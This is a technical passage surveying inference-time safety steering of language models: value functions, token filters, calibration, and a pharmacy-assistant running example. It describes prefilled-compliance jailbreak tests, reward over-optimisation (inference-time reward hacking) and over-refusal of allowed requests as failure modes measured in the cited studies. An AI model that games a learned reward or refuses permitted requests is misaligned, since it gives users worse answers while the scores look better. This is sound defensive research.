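A real network is unlikely to behave like this, since it applies the same weights to a prefix as to a complete response and the two share most of their words. The theorem shows that accuracy on complete responses is no evidence of accuracy on prefixes. Experiments are needed to measure how large the problem is in practice, and the correlations between partial and final scores in earlier work were mixed.

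A more recent comparison suggests that prefix scores are somewhat informative but miss much of what the reward model has learned. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* tested ARGS on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a strong modern reward model. On harmful requests with the opening of a compliant answer already filled in, the attack success rate was 54.0% without steering, 43.1% with ARGS and 34.3% with best-of-64, which used the same reward model on finished responses. On harmless prompts, the refusal rate was 6.0% without steering, 4.0% with ARGS and 0.4% with best-of-64. Best-of-64 generates 64 times as much text as unsteered decoding, so the methods were not compared at equal compute.

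### Training a value function

Instead of reusing an ordinary reward model, developers can train a value function, which for a prefix $y_{\le t}$ estimates

$$V(x,y_{\le t})=\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[r(x,y)\mid x,y_{\le t}\big].$$

The simplest way to train a network to score prefixes is to sample complete responses from the base model, score them, and use each response's final score as the target for all its prefixes. If 100 sampled responses begin with "It is best to take" and 20 of them comply, the training data pairs that prefix with a target of 1 twenty times and 0 eighty times. The prediction with the lowest squared error is the average, 0.2. Yang and Klein's FUDGE used final outcomes in this way in 2021.

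Mudgal and colleagues use a second method based on the Bellman identity. For a response that has not ended,

$$V(x,y_{\le t})=\sum_v\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid x,y_{\le t})\,V(x,y_{\le t}\,v),$$

and once the response ends, $V$ equals the reward. In the pharmacy example, the value of "It is best to" must be $0.6\times0.2+0.3\times0.8+0.1\times0.9=0.45$. During training, the right-hand side, computed with the network's current estimates, becomes the target for the left-hand side. Information about the reward thus spreads backwards from the ends of responses to their beginnings.

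The Bellman method can learn from text that the base model did not write, such as old conversation logs, because it uses the base model's probabilities to average over possible next tokens. Training therefore requires access to those probabilities. Mudgal and colleagues suggest starting with final scores as targets, which converges faster, and switching to Bellman targets later.

Their value functions were much less accurate than the reward model they were trained to predict. On finished responses, where the value should equal the reward, the Bellman version ranked 58.8% of test pairs correctly and the FUDGE version 62.6%, compared with 69.6% for the reward model. They suspect that noisy training data caused the gap.

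### A value function belongs to one reward and one model

$V$ is an expectation over the base model's completions, so the same reward function gives different values for different models. Suppose the pharmacy replaces its base model with one that usually follows "take" with "the dose printed on the leaflet". The rules and the reward function stay the same, but the value of "take" might rise from 0.2 to 0.7. The old value function would then steer the new model away from a good opening. If the new model were worse, the old values would be too high and the decoder would let dangerous openings through.

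Changing the rules also changes the values. If the pharmacy allowed dose recommendations, the value of "take" would rise even though the base model would still complete it the same way. A reward model needs replacing only when the specification changes, but a value function also needs replacing when the base model changes. Even changing the temperature alters the completions and therefore the values.

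Rashid and colleagues avoid tying the scorer to the base model by training a Bradley–Terry reward model on prefixes. They cut both responses in each preference pair after the same number of tokens, for every possible length, and label the preferred response's prefix as better. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the gap between two prefix scores gives the probability that the first prefix leads to the preferred response. But this probability depends on how responses in the dataset continue, so a prefix that usually ends safely there will score well even if the base model usually finishes it unsafely.

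The labels can also be misleading, because the method labels one opening as better than the other even if the two responses differ only in their last sentence. Rashid and colleagues also prove that each prefix length has its own tilted distribution, so decoding with these scores does not sample from a single one. The next-token probabilities are proportional to the ratio of the distributions for two successive lengths. In tests on three datasets and two base models, their method still did better than ARGS and controlled decoding, and about as well as the fine-tuning methods PPO and DPO.

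### Tilting by the value

The controlled decoding of Mudgal and colleagues multiplies each token's probability by the exponential of its scaled value:

$$\pi_\lambda(v\mid x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,e^{\lambda V(x,\,y_{<t}v)}.$$

With $\lambda=2$, the products for the three tokens are $0.6e^{0.4}=0.895$, $0.3e^{1.6}=1.486$ and $0.1e^{1.8}=0.605$. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.30 for "take", 0.50 for "ask" and 0.20 for "read". The decoder samples from these probabilities, so it still writes "take" about three times in ten. The value network scores the whole vocabulary in one call per token, whereas ARGS scores each candidate separately.

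The rule is similar to sampling exactly from the tilted distribution for whole responses, but not identical. For a reward that is 1 for a compliant response and 0 otherwise, exact sampling would multiply each token's probability by $1-V+Ve^{\lambda}$. That gives 0.35, 0.47 and 0.17 in the example, so the difference at one token is small. But the same $\lambda$ can have a much larger effect under controlled decoding, because it applies a new tilt at every token, while exact sampling spreads a single tilt over the whole response.

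Mudgal and colleagues tested the rule on a small PaLM 2 model and used a separate, larger reward model to judge the results. Token-by-token steering barely improved safety. Using the same value function to choose among sampled blocks of 32 tokens worked much better, though best-of-N was better still. When the reward was the length of the response, which a program can measure exactly, token-by-token steering achieved a better balance of reward and divergence than PPO. The learned safety scores were therefore probably the weak point. Safety gains were more reasonable when measured with the steering reward model than with the independent one, and Mudgal and colleagues attribute part of the failure to over-optimisation.

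### Reward models built from next-token probabilities

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, give the reward model the form of a language model. Their autoregressive reward model defines the reward of a response as its log-probability under a second network $\pi_r$:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_t\log\pi_r(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Training uses the usual preference pairs and Bradley–Terry loss, with these sums in place of the ordinary scores. The reward therefore splits into one term per token, and the decoder can sample from

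$$\tilde\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\pi_r(v\mid x,y_{<t})^{1/\beta}.$$

If the reward model assigns 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 to the pharmacy's three tokens and $\beta=1$, the resulting probabilities are about 0.22, 0.67 and 0.11. Each new token needs one run of each network, however many candidates there are. The two networks must share a vocabulary because the rule multiplies their probabilities token by token.

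Xu and colleagues prove that an autoregressive reward model can specify any tilted distribution that an ordinary reward model can, even though its rewards are log-probabilities and so are never positive. For any reward $r$, they subtract the constant $\log\sum_z e^{r(x,z)}$ from the scores of all responses to a prompt $x$. The resulting scores are the log-probabilities of a distribution over responses, and subtracting the constant changes neither the Bradley–Terry preferences nor the tilted distribution.

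The proof covers the target distribution over complete responses, but token-by-token sampling may not reach it. Suppose a response starts with "take" or "ask", each with probability 0.5 under both networks. After "take", the base model recommends a dose 90% of the time and quotes the leaflet 10% of the time, while the reward model gives those continuations 10% and 90%. After "ask", both networks always mention the pharmacist. With $\beta=1$:

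| | Starts with "take" | Recommends a dose |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 45% |
| Token-by-token sampling | 50% | 25% |
| Exact tilted distribution | 15% | 8% |

The exact distribution avoids "take" because the base model tends to continue it badly. The autoregressive reward model contains no information about how the base model tends to continue a text, so the decoder starts to steer only after it has written "take". For the same reason, an operator can attach the reward model to a new base model without retraining if the vocabularies match.

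Xu and colleagues found that GenARM clearly outperformed earlier decoding-time methods and matched DPO, and that a 7-billion-parameter reward model could steer a frozen 70-billion-parameter model. They also looked at the scores of individual words in two replies about how to treat people who disagree with you. A reward model trained for harmlessness scored "respect" and "kind" high and "ignore" and "cruel" low. This is encouraging for general harmlessness, but the pharmacy's rule depends on who is recommending the dose, which cannot be determined from any single word. Direct successors to *GenARM*, such as *PARM* (2025) and *UniARM* (2026), adapt its reward model to balance several objectives.

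### Removing tokens below a threshold

The value-filtered decoding of Einbinder and colleagues removes every token whose value is below a threshold $c$ and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged:

$$\pi_c(v\mid x,y_{<t})=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\mathbf 1\{V(x,y_{<t}v)\ge c\}}{Z_c}.$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $Z_c$ is the total probability of the remaining tokens. With $c=0.5$, the decoder removes "take" and divides the other two probabilities by 0.4, which gives 0.75 and 0.25. Among distributions that avoid the forbidden tokens, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the base model.

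| Rule | "take" | "ask" | "read" | Expected value | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Additive, $w=1$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Tilt, $\lambda=2$ | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| Filter, $c=0.5$ | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.92 |

A tilt with $\lambda$ of about 6.6 would match the filter's expected value with a slightly lower divergence of 0.85. The filter has an advantage when every candidate token is acceptable. If the three values were 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the filter would leave the base model's probabilities unchanged, but the tilt with $\lambda=2$ would change them to 0.54, 0.33 and 0.13. Such changes can harm fluency and helpfulness without preventing any violation.

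With exact values and a reward of 0 or 1, the filter would eliminate violations on any prompt whose starting value is at least $c$. The value of a prefix is the average of the values one token later, so whenever a prefix passes, at least one next token does too. At the last token, the value is the reward, so the filter blocks any ending that breaks the rules. Violations that remain on these prompts in practice must therefore come from errors in the estimated values or from testing too few candidates. Einbinder and colleagues state a weaker result, that filtering never reduces expected safety.

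### The bound on unnecessary interventions

An unnecessary intervention is one that changes a response which would have been safe anyway. If $p(x)$ is the base model's probability of a safe response to prompt $x$, and the values are exact, Einbinder and colleagues prove that

$$\Pr\big(V_t<c\text{ at some }t\mid\text{safe}\big)\;\le\;\frac{c}{1-c}\;\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{1-p(x)}{p(x)}\,\Big|\,\text{safe}\right],$$

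where $V_t$ is the value after $t$ tokens of an unsteered response.

With $p(x)=0.9$ on every prompt and $c=0.3$, the bound is $\tfrac{0.3}{0.7}\times\tfrac{0.1}{0.9}$, or about 4.8%. Their proof uses martingales (the mathematics of fair games), but simple counting gives the same figure. Out of 1,000 base responses, 100 are unsafe. When a response's value first falls below 0.3, its chance of ending safely is below 30%, so at least 70% of the responses that fall below the threshold end up unsafe. Since only 100 responses are unsafe, at most $100/0.7\approx 143$ can fall below the threshold. At most 43 of those would have been safe, which is 4.8% of the 900 safe responses. The same argument holds if 0.9 is only the average over prompts.

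A higher threshold weakens the bound. It is 11% at $c=0.5$ and 26% at $c=0.7$, and it reaches 100% at $c=0.9$.

The counting step fails when the values are estimates, because it requires a value below 0.3 to mean a less than 30% chance of a safe ending. Suppose the pharmacy's value function drops to 0.2 whenever "mg" appears. The filter would then disturb nearly every response that properly quotes the leaflet. The estimators that Einbinder and colleagues trained ranked responses well, but their predicted probabilities were off by 13 to 20 percentage points on average.

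### Calibrating the threshold

Einbinder and colleagues restore a guarantee with conformal risk control, a method for setting thresholds from held-out data. They let the base model answer a set of new prompts, keep only the safe responses, and record the lowest estimated value each one reaches. The filter would have intervened on a response exactly when this minimum is below the threshold $c$. To keep the rate of unnecessary interventions within a target $\alpha$, they choose the highest $c$ that leaves at most $\lfloor(n+1)\alpha\rfloor-1$ of the $n$ minimums below it. With 860 safe responses and $\alpha=5\%$, at most 42 minimums may be below the threshold.

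This guarantee holds for any estimator, however poor, provided that future prompts and responses resemble the calibration set. It holds only on average, so the filter could still disturb most answers on one topic if it disturbed few on the others. It also does not limit safety violations, because a poor estimator leads to a low threshold, which lets more of them through.

### How well the filter works

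The experiments used three base models of up to 8 billion parameters. Einbinder and colleagues trained a three-layer network to estimate the value from the base model's hidden state, so steering did not need a second language model. They sampled 16 or 24 responses to each of 5,000 prompts and labeled them using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a judge. At each step, the decoder draws one token and keeps it if it passes. Otherwise it draws up to 39 more and takes the first that passes, or the one with the highest estimated value if none does.

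The results on HH-RLHF show what different targets $\alpha$ bring. The base model's responses were harmless 84% of the time.

| Target $\alpha$ | Harmless | Helpful | Responses unchanged | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83% | 50% | 83% | 69 |
| 0.25 | 90% | 48% | 64% | 65 |
| 0.45 | 94% | 45% | 44% | 62 |
| 0.65 | 96% | 43% | 31% | 57 |
| 0.85 | 96% | 42% | 13% | 45 |

The standard errors are about 2 percentage points for harmlessness and 3.5 for helpfulness, so the fall in helpfulness is fairly uncertain. The strictest target produced no measurable gain in safety. About 17% of responses changed at that setting, but changed safe responses can account for only about 4% of all responses, so the filter must have altered most of the unsafe responses without making them safe. A low threshold removes the worst next token but still allows a continuation that is likely to go wrong.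 Harmlessness reached 94% only when the operator accepted changes to up to 45% of safe responses.

Changing a response can also make it worse. In one published example, the base model declines to explain how to make a petrol bomb, while the filtered version opens similarly but then describes one.

With the same value estimates and at a given level of safety, the filter kept its output much closer to the base model's than ARGS, CARDS and controlled decoding did. Its balance between safety and helpfulness was about the same as theirs, with no advantage on one of the three datasets. The same judge labelled the training data and scored the final responses, so the safety figures partly measure how well the filter satisfies that judge. The researchers agreed with the judge's labels on 256 of 280 examples.

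Einbinder and colleagues also argue that the filter tolerates errors better than the tilt, because an error matters only if it moves a value across the threshold. In the pharmacy example, errors of up to 0.29 would change nothing. But if "ask" had a value of 0.55, an error of 0.1 could remove it and leave "read" as the only option. The same error can shift at most 10% of the probability under a tilt with $\lambda=2$. The filter is therefore more robust only when few tokens have values near the threshold.

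With random noise added to the estimates, the filter's responses were harmless more often than those of controlled decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons. The tilt in those comparisons was weak, with $\lambda=0.2$, the lowest setting tested elsewhere in the paper. The test did not measure unnecessary interventions, which noise would probably make more frequent.

### Changing vectors instead of token scores

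Some methods use the reward to change the network's internal vectors. Just before computing the logits, a language model summarises the text so far in a vector of a few thousand numbers, the pre-logit vector $z_t$. A final linear layer turns this into the logits $Wz_t+b$. RE-Control adds a vector $u_t$ to $z_t$ and adjusts $u_t$ by gradient ascent to increase a learned value function. According to *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025), training that value function involved collecting responses to 349,000 prompts.

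Kanai and colleagues' method, AISP, does not use a value function. It adds random noise to the pre-logit vector at every token, generates a batch of complete responses and scores them with an ordinary reward model. It then averages the noise, giving more weight to the noise behind high-scoring responses, and centres the next batch's noise on that average. After several rounds, it returns the highest-scoring response from any round. Unlike best-of-N, AISP uses early samples to direct later ones. It reached higher rewards than best-of-N for the same number of samples, and it outperformed RE-Control.

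Adding $u_t$ to the pre-logit vector adds $Wu_t$ to the logits, so these methods still change token scores. They use the few thousand numbers in $u_t$ to change the scores of the whole vocabulary, and the scores of tokens with similar rows in $W$ rise or fall together. The operator needs access to the model's internals, which is rarely available for a rented model.

SEA, a 2025 method, uses the reward's gradient to update the logits directly, but *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* reports that this often makes the text incoherent. In the paper's tests, SEA lowered attack success from 54.0% to 42.2%, but an AI judge's average helpfulness score fell from 8.03 to 7.34. The paper's own method, GGRO (2026), intervenes less often. When the base model is uncertain about the next token, GGRO uses the reward model's gradient to choose a token that should raise the reward,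 inserts it, and lets the base model continue to the next uncertain point. It repeats this a few times for each segment and keeps the highest-scoring version. GGRO therefore still relies on reward scores for unfinished text, while AISP scores only complete responses.

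## Setting the strength of the reward and checking for over-optimisation

Every decoding rule has a number that weighs the score against the base model's probabilities. It is $1/\beta$ in the tilted distribution, $w$ in ARGS, the number of samples in best-of-N and the threshold $c$ in value-filtered decoding. If steering is too weak, violations get through, and a small change in strength can matter a lot. GGRO, for example, intervenes less often as its entropy threshold rises. When *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* raised the threshold from 1.5 to 2.0 in a test on 100 harmful prompts, inserted tokens fell from 9.7% to 6.3% of the text and attack success rose from 26% to 38%.

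Steering that is too strong or too crude can also make the text less coherent and less accurate. With a 3-billion-parameter base model, SEA lowered attack success only from 67.8% to 64.1%, while accuracy on MMLU-Pro exam questions fell from 39.5% to 30.7%. The pharmacy's assistant might end every reply with "please speak to your pharmacist" because the phrase scores well, or refuse to repeat a leaflet that the rules let it quote (over-refusal). An operator can spot these faults by reading the output. Over-optimisation is harder to notice because the score keeps improving while the quality it is meant to measure gets worse.

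### Why a higher score can mean a worse response

A reward model's score is the response's true quality plus an error, so selecting the highest score favours large errors as well as good responses. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, analyse the simplest case, in which quality $X$ and error $Z$ are independent and normally distributed. Each extra point of score then brings, on average,

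$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

points of quality. If the variances are equal, a response that scores 3 points above average is on average 1.5 points better. The operator gets half the improvement that the score suggests, but more selection never makes the result worse.

For quality to fall, the errors must be worse among the highest scores than elsewhere. Suppose that one base response in 1,000 contains a phrase that the reward model badly misreads, so the response scores 10 although its true quality is −5. The other responses follow the normal case, with an average quality of 0 and both variances equal to 1. Best-of-N then gives:

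| Samples | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 8.0 | −2.3 |

The chance of drawing at least one response that the reward model overrates is only 3% with 30 samples but 63% with 1,000, and best-of-N always picks such a response when there is one. An accuracy test on a few hundred ordinary responses would probably miss the problem.

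Gao and colleagues expect most of the fall with real reward models to come from responses unlike the training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length even when it no longer helps. In other experiments, they saw optimised models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues needed many measurements, and human labels were too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then selected responses with the small models and scored those responses with the gold one.

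For best-of-N, the gold score followed a simple curve in $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the base model:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\,d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at $d=a/2b$ and returns to the base model's level at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. For example, if the peak came at 20 samples, the whole gain would be gone by about 10,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data on up to 1,000 samples, then found that it predicted the results well for up to 60,000.

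Larger reward models and more data both improved gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Four times as much data helped substantially, while training for four passes over the same data brought no improvement. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, so an operator can't apply a divergence limit from one method to the other.

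The experiment used GPT-3 models, and its gold standard was itself a reward model, so it did not measure any gap between what the labels reward and what people want. For a specification, that gap would include every rule the labellers misunderstood.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how the right strength depends on the number of comparisons $M$ behind the reward model. In their theoretical model, true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses suits any given prompt. With a divergence of at most $K$, no method can gain more than

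$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Once $K$ exceeds the second term, further steering brings no benefit and may do harm. Best-of-N's divergence grows roughly as $\log N$, so the largest useful $N$ grows at most in proportion to $M$. With the best procedure that Aouad and colleagues construct, it grows as $\sqrt M$. Ten times as many comparisons would therefore justify between three and ten times as many samples.

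They tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward rose with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 97% to 99% of its variation when the labels had no noise. Tilting gave almost the same results as best-of-N. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fitted about as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. The experiments used general chat prompts and no human labels.

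Recent experiments need no gold reward model because they use questions with known answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, applied best-of-N to school maths problems from GSM8K. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* reports that accuracy on MMLU-Pro also rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, using 2 to 48 samples and a much stronger reward model.

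*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that this rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of inference-time methods, including best-of-N. An operator should expect it from a learned scorer, though not from every scorer, since independent normal errors never make quality fall. The paper proposes HedgeTune, an algorithm that looks for the best strength setting instead of changing the reward model.

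### Penalising unusual responses and limiting concentration

Yu and colleagues lower the scores of unusual responses. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses from the base model. The network predicts poorly on unusual responses, so a large squared error is a sign that the reward model may be unreliable there. The decoder subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward as a penalty and picks the response with the highest resulting score. In a separate sweep on GSM8K, accuracy at 512 samples was 71.2% with the reward alone and 81.0% with a weight of 0.8 on the penalty.

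The penalty alone, with no reward, reached 79.8%, so most of the benefit came from choosing typical responses. On BIG-Bench Hard, the penalty alone did better than the penalty and reward combined (22.1% against 11.0%). Choosing typical responses works where the base model's usual answer is good. If the base model usually breaks one of the pharmacy's rules, a violation is typical and the penalty favours it.

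Many systems first apply a safety filter, then use a reward model to rank the responses that pass. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows how the two can fail together. If 1% of the base model's responses are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe response, best-of-N returns an unsafe response at least 63% of the time with 100 samples and 99% with 500. This can happen even when the filter's average error is tiny, because the outcome depends on how the reward model ranks the few violations that the filter lets through.

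They also prove a limit on the damage. Let $\kappa$ be the unsafe share of the responses that pass the filter. Let $C$ measure how strongly the final selection concentrates on some of those responses, with $C=1$ if it simply picks one at random. The chance of an unsafe result is at most

$$\kappa+\sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)}.$$

With $\kappa=1\%$ and $C=2$, this is about 11%, however many samples the decoder draws. An operator can keep $C$ low by clipping the rewards and penalising concentration, but the decoder can still select violations that passed the filter, and only a better filter would remove those.

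### Putting a price on safety violations

A single reward for both helpfulness and safety hides the trade-off between them. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use separate models for a helpfulness reward $r$ and a safety cost $c$. Their method, LARA, maximises helpfulness, less the usual KL penalty, while keeping the average cost within a budget $\tau$. The solution is a tilted distribution with the combined reward

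$$r_\lambda(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,c(x,y).$$

Here $\lambda\ge 0$ is the price of one unit of cost, while $\beta$ still controls how far the output moves from the base model.

Suppose a customer asks the pharmacy's assistant about ibuprofen, and the decoder has three candidates:

| Response | $r$ | $c$ | $r-\lambda c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a dose | 5 | 3 | $5-3\lambda$ |
| Quotes the leaflet | 4 | 1 | $4-\lambda$ |
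| Only refers the customer to the pharmacist | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The recommendation scores highest when $\lambda$ is below 0.5. At $\lambda=0.5$, the recommendation and the quotation both score 3.5. The quotation then scores highest until $\lambda=2$, where it ties with the referral. Above 2, the assistant only makes referrals. The pharmacy's rules allow leaflet quotations, so the cost model is wrong to give the quotation a cost of 1, and a high $\lambda$ turns that error into over-refusal.

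To find the right price, LARA minimises a function of $\lambda$ alone:

$$g(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb E_x\Big[\log\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta}\Big]+\lambda\tau .$$

Its slope is $\tau$ minus the average cost under the tilted distribution. Raising $\lambda$ never raises that average cost, so a binary search can find the $\lambda$ at which the cost meets the budget. In the example, if the base model produces the three responses equally often and $\beta=\tau=1$, the average cost is 1.21 at $\lambda=1$, which is too high, and 0.56 at $\lambda=2$, which is lower than necessary. Repeatedly halving the interval gives $\lambda\approx1.23$. If the cost is already within budget at $\lambda=0$, no penalty is needed.

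For the real calibration, Chittepu and colleagues sampled 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. They reweighted these samples for each trial value of $\lambda$ instead of generating new ones. They repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the data, which took about two minutes, and used the 97.5th percentile of the results to be cautious.

#### The finite-sample guarantee

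With $n$ prompts and $K$ responses to each, the calibrated $\lambda$ differs from the ideal one by at most $\varepsilon/\mu$ with probability $1-\delta$. Here $\mu$ is a lower bound on the curvature of $g$, and $\varepsilon$ is an error with one part that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ and another that shrinks as $1/\sqrt K$. The theorem assumes that rewards and costs are bounded, that $g$ has a single minimum inside the search range, and that the calibration prompts are drawn independently from the distribution the system will face in use.

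The theorem's constants are so large that its conditions require more than nine million responses per prompt when the bounds on $r$ and $c$, the top of the search range and $\beta$ all equal 1. It therefore shows that calibration converges eventually, but only experiments can show whether 20 responses are enough. It also concerns the average learned cost, so it does not rule out a rare serious violation or one that the cost model misses.

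#### Results

The main experiments used Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B with best-of-20. Lower values of $\lambda$ than the calibrated one broke the budget, and higher ones gave up helpfulness unnecessarily. A sweep on Llama shows how the price changes with the budget:

| Budget $\tau$ | Calibrated $\lambda$ | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
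| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | infeasible |

Between −4.25 and −4.50, the price rises tenfold for very little extra safety. The operator can tell from a jump like this that selecting among the base model's outputs will add little more safety.

LARA replaces a hand-picked $\lambda$ with a hand-picked budget, $\tau$. Chittepu and colleagues used a budget of −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen, choosing each to suit the model's existing costs. Neither number corresponds to a violation rate, because scores learned from comparisons have no fixed zero. The pharmacy would have to label responses at several budgets to find the violation rate at each.

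Separate 7-billion-parameter reward and cost models scored the Llama responses to 1,024 test prompts. By these scores, best-of-20 with the calibrated $\lambda$ had the best balance of reward and cost of any decoding-time method, but Safe-RLHF, which fine-tunes the base model, did better. Token-by-token methods can use the same combined reward only as a heuristic, and they were all less helpful than the unsteered model.

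GPT-4o-mini, used as a second judge, gave best-of-20's responses almost the same ratings at $\lambda=0$, the calibrated value and a much higher one. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate models, so both ratings seem to have measured overall quality. This is plausible, but the same result would appear if $\lambda$ mostly changed features that affect learned cost models' scores but don't matter to people or other judges. Human labels based on written rules could show which explanation is right.

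### Finding where to stop

An operator can choose the strength by increasing it from zero on prompts not used in training or calibration. For best-of-N, this sweep needs only one large batch of samples per prompt, since the operator can simulate smaller values of $N$ with subsets of the batch. Reweighting the same batch approximates the tilted distribution at any $\beta$.

At each reward strength, a second scorer that was not used for steering should judge the output. The reward reported for ARGS came from the same model that steered it, so it could not have revealed over-optimisation. A separate model trained on the same comparisons is not enough, because it may have learned the same mistakes. For the pharmacy, the best second scorers would be staff who check responses against the written rules. A language model given the rules could handle larger volumes if staff check a sample of its judgements.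 Staff and the model should rate compliance and helpfulness separately, and the operator should read the highest-scoring responses, because misreadings of the rules are concentrated there.

Over-refusal needs a separate test on prompts that the specification allows. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* tested its method, GGRO, on the safe prompts of XSTest, which resemble harmful requests. With the 8-billion-parameter base model, GGRO reduced refusals of these prompts from 6.0% to 3.6% and attack success from 54.0% to 26.2%. Stronger safety steering therefore doesn't have to increase refusals of safe prompts. The reported refusal rates are all multiples of 0.4%, which fits 250 prompts, so the difference is about six refusals. GGRO still refused some safe prompts, including a question about Minnie Mouse's home address.

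A general test like XSTest provides little information about how the assistant applies the pharmacy's rules. The pharmacy's staff should write allowed questions that come close to forbidden ones, such as "What is the maximum daily dose on the leaflet?" If the assistant refuses none of 300 such questions, its true refusal rate on similar questions is probably below 1%.

The operator should choose the last strength before the second judgement starts to fall, or a lower one if refusals of allowed requests exceed an agreed limit. If neighbouring settings give results too close to tell apart, the weaker setting is safer. The chosen setting needs a final test on fresh prompts, because picking the best of several noisy measurements is itself a mild form of over-optimisation. The sweep should also go far enough to find the peak. GGRO's test did not, because its accuracy on MMLU-Pro was still rising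 after eight rounds of refinement, the most the paper tried.

### Carrying a setting over to another specification

A calibrated strength is specific to one scorer, base model, decoding rule and mix of prompts. If the pharmacy keeps its rules and only wants a stricter budget, it can reuse the scored samples and rerun the binary search, with no new labels or training.

A change in the rules, however, can require a new $\lambda$. Suppose the pharmacy now forbids the assistant from quoting doses at all, and a new cost model gives the three responses costs of 3, 3 and 0. Under the old rules, $\lambda=0.75$ selected the leaflet quotation. With the new costs, the combined rewards are 2.75, 1.75 and 2, so the same $\lambda$ selects the dose recommendation, which violates both sets of rules. Any value above 1 would select the referral. Even a change of units requires a new $\lambda$, since doubling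 every cost halves the right value.

Quality may also start to fall with less steering under the new scorer than under the old one. If the pharmacy has only a few hundred comparisons for its new rules, the results of Gao and colleagues and of Aouad and colleagues suggest that quality will peak earlier and at a lower level. A number of samples that was safe with the old scorer could then be well past the peak.

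Recalibration can't make up for a cost model that hasn't learned a rule. If the pharmacy forbids the assistant to discuss other customers' prescriptions, the old cost model may give such a response a cost of 0, and then no value of $\lambda$ will penalise it. Finding a new $\lambda$ takes minutes once the responses have scores, but the pharmacy first needs a scorer that detects the new violations.

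## Building a reward model for a new specification, and why the old one may not do

*Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) proposes a rival to decoding-time methods and argues that they can't adapt quickly because every new objective needs a newly learned reward function. This objection is too broad, because some changes to a specification need only a new threshold or a short program. But it does apply to the pharmacy's new rule about other customers' prescriptions, which the old scorer was not trained on.

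### The procedure

The pharmacy should first word the rule so that two readers would apply it the same way. "Do not discuss other customers' prescriptions" does not make clear whether a mother may ask about her young son's antibiotics. Loose wording makes every later label less reliable. When Zhang and colleagues had a GPT-4-based classifier sort risky prompts into categories, its agreement with human judgement was 83% with their eight concise definitions, but only 65% with the longer, more overlapping list from the BeaverTails dataset. Leike and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that some intentions may be impossible to word precisely, in which case the pharmacy has to define the rule through labelled examples.

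The pharmacy then needs prompts that test the rule. Zhang and colleagues use requests that the rules fully allow, forbid or partly allow. For the pharmacy, these might be "Does this leaflet mention alcohol?", "What is my neighbour taking for her heart?" and "When do you close, and has my neighbour collected her tablets?" Ordinary chat logs probably contain few such questions. In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) had only 40 prompts for each of several specifications, and many were unlikely to provoke a violation. They used a language model to write 2,000 more per specification, removed near-duplicates and kept 1,024.

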